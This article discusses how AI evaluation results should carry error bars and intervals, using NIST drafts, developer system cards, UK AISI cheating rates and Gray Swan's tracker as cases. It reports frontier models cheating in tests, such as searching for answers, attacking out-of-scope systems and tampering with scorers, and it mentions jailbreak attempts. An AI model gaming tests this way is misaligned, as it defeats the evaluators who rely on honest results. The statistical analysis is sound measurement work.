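The US government has so far offered voluntary guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST announced an initial public draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft is for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents. It has sections on setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

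NIST calls the practices preliminary and asked commenters which were established and which were still emerging. Its separate statistical guidance, AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy.

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that the necessary tools already exist but that researchers have adopted them unevenly. The post lists hardware, the test environment, the evaluation procedure and random sampling of outputs as sources of variability. All of these can change the result on the same case, so even this call for error bars emphasizes repeated runs.

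### Claims in developers' reports

AI developers publish system cards, which report on the tests they ran on a new model. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in tests with realistic browsing and workplace settings. OpenAI gives no rate, confidence interval or significance test for this comparison, so "significantly" may mean only "considerably" rather than statistically significant.

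In either sense, the claim goes beyond the observed results. OpenAI would need enough repeated runs to show that the gap in the tested scenarios wasn't due to chance. To extend the claim to other workplaces, it would also need a paired comparison across scenarios and a reason to think that those scenarios were typical.

Anthropic has labeled the error bars on recent benchmark results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, objects that the label doesn't show whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. Read literally, the label describes resampling a model's repeated attempts at each problem while the problems stay the same, so the bars would cover only run-to-run variation. Such bars are suitable for estimating the fixed-set rate, but Miller and Anthropic's own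 article on statistics recommend estimating the population rate.

### Cheating rates from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system while following stated rules. Some searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

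The text of AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* gives no interval for these rates, but it does discuss labelling error. An AI monitor read each record of a model's reasoning and actions and may have missed some cheating, so AISI calls the rates lower bounds on detected attempts. They are lower bounds only if the monitor's false alarms, which AISI worked to reduce, were rarer than its misses.

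AISI's main finding, that every model it tested attempted to cheat, needs no interval because one confirmed attempt by each model is enough to establish it. Its claim about capability is much weaker. AISI sees no clear trend across the models and takes this as a sign that training methods, as well as raw capability, shape how much a model cheats. That may be true, but with five models only a perfect rank correlation would be significant. Under Fisher's formula, even an observed correlation of zero would have an interval of −0.88 to 0.88.

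### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly reports results from the company's own safety tests. In one test, agents do ordinary tasks that they could complete by cheating, for example by tampering with the scorer. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker covers 20 models, and its main page shows rates without intervals, such as 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon.

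Gray Swan does calculate intervals. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports one of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate was 4.1%. The article doesn't specify what variation the interval covers, but the figures offer a clue. If it is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, so there were at least 125 runs. The run-to-run standard error can then be at most

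√(0.041 × 0.959 / 125) = 1.8 points

It would be that large only if there were just five runs per scenario and the model had about the same 4% chance of cheating in every scenario, which is unlikely. So the interval probably also includes uncertainty from the choice of scenarios.

Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% lies just outside Claude's interval, but this doesn't establish that Claude cheats less. If Neon's standard error is at least as large as Claude's and the two models' errors are independent, the gap is at most about 1.6 standard errors of the difference. Comparing the models scenario by scenario might be more precise.

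The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much better supported. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and even if each environment provided only one independent observation, the standard error of Flash's rate would be at most 14.6 points. Flash's rate would still be more than four standard errors above Astra's.

Gray Swan describes the tracker as a record of how models behave on safety tests. The company's co-founder Zico Kolter, quoted by Faisal, goes further and says he wants to know that "there is reasonable alignment in there by default". The company's researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, so no interval can show how well 25 of them represent an agent's default behaviour.

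Very large samples don't solve this problem. Gray Swan also reports 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts by people competing to break models' safeguards, a success rate of 2.8%. The textbook formula, which assumes independent attempts, gives a standard error of 0.007 percentage points. But the attempts came from 4,508 people who chose their own attacks, and only 1,179 of those people ever succeeded, so the attempts are far from independent.

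### Standard errors or 95% intervals in charts

Arawjo's main complaint is that developers who do draw error bars usually extend them one standard error in each direction. For a roughly normal estimate, such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but viewers tend to assume that it almost certainly does. A 95% interval is about twice as long. Arawjo found only one report, by the evaluation group METR, that used 95% intervals as error bars. The data company Scale AI labelled its bars only as a "range".

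In PhoneSafety, whether two models' error bars overlap can depend on whether the bars show one standard error or a 95% interval. Gemini 3.1 Pro's safe-action rate was 62.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's was 57.9%. Bars of one standard error would run from 60.1% to 63.9% for Gemini and from 56.0% to 59.8% for Claude, so they would not overlap. The 95% intervals, 58.4% to 65.6% and 54.2% to 61.6%, do overlap, and the p-value for the difference is 0.12 if the two models' outcomes are independent.

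Longer bars cause the opposite mistake. The table gives the p-value for two independent scores with equal standard errors when their bars just touch.

| Type of bar | Length in each direction (standard errors) | p-value when two bars just touch |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error (68%) | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 83% interval | 1.39 | 0.05 |
| 90% interval | 1.64 | 0.02 |
| 95% interval | 1.96 | 0.006 |

Arawjo acknowledges this and considers some extra caution reasonable, since benchmarks are imperfect measures anyway. With 83% intervals, bars that just touch would correspond to the usual 5% significance threshold, but only if the scores are independent, and scores from models tested on the same cases rarely are. An evaluator who wants to show that one model beats another should plot the paired difference between their scores with its own interval.

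The choice between standard errors and confidence intervals matters less in a table, where readers can convert a labelled standard error into an interval or combine two standard errors to compare independent scores. Arawjo agrees that developers should report standard errors too. Without a label, readers can't tell whether "± 2" is the half-width of a 95% interval, making the interval four points wide, or a standard error, making it nearly eight points wide.

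Arawjo would also replace hard-edged error bars with bars that are solid out to the 95% interval, then fade to 20% opacity at the 99% limit and 2% at the 99.9% limit. A hard edge encourages viewers to treat values just inside it as possible and values just outside as ruled out. In experiments by Correll and Gleicher in 2014, people drew more accurate conclusions from charts in which the colour fades gradually beyond the 95% interval.

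### The cost of repeated runs

Cost is a common reason for running each case only once, and a reasonable one for agents, which may take dozens of steps on a single task. Even short answers become expensive in large numbers. Orly and colleagues typically generated 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, and needed about 14,000 GPU hours for models of at most 20 billion parameters.

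Calculating an error bar takes far fewer runs than that study used. Miller's interval for new cases requires one run per case, so the need for extra runs is no reason to leave it out. For the fixed-set rate, one run is enough to put an upper limit on the standard error, and Zhou and colleagues found that two or three are enough to estimate it.

An evaluator who can't run the full test set twice can rerun a random subset. Suppose she reruns 100 of PhoneSafety's 684 cases, which adds about 15% more case runs, and 12 outcomes change. Half the share of changed outcomes, 0.06, estimates the average within-case variance, so the run-to-run standard error for the full set is √(0.06/684), or 0.9 points. Because the subset is small, this estimate is imprecise, but the true value probably lies between 0.7 and 1.2 points, well below the 1.9 she would have to assume after a single run.
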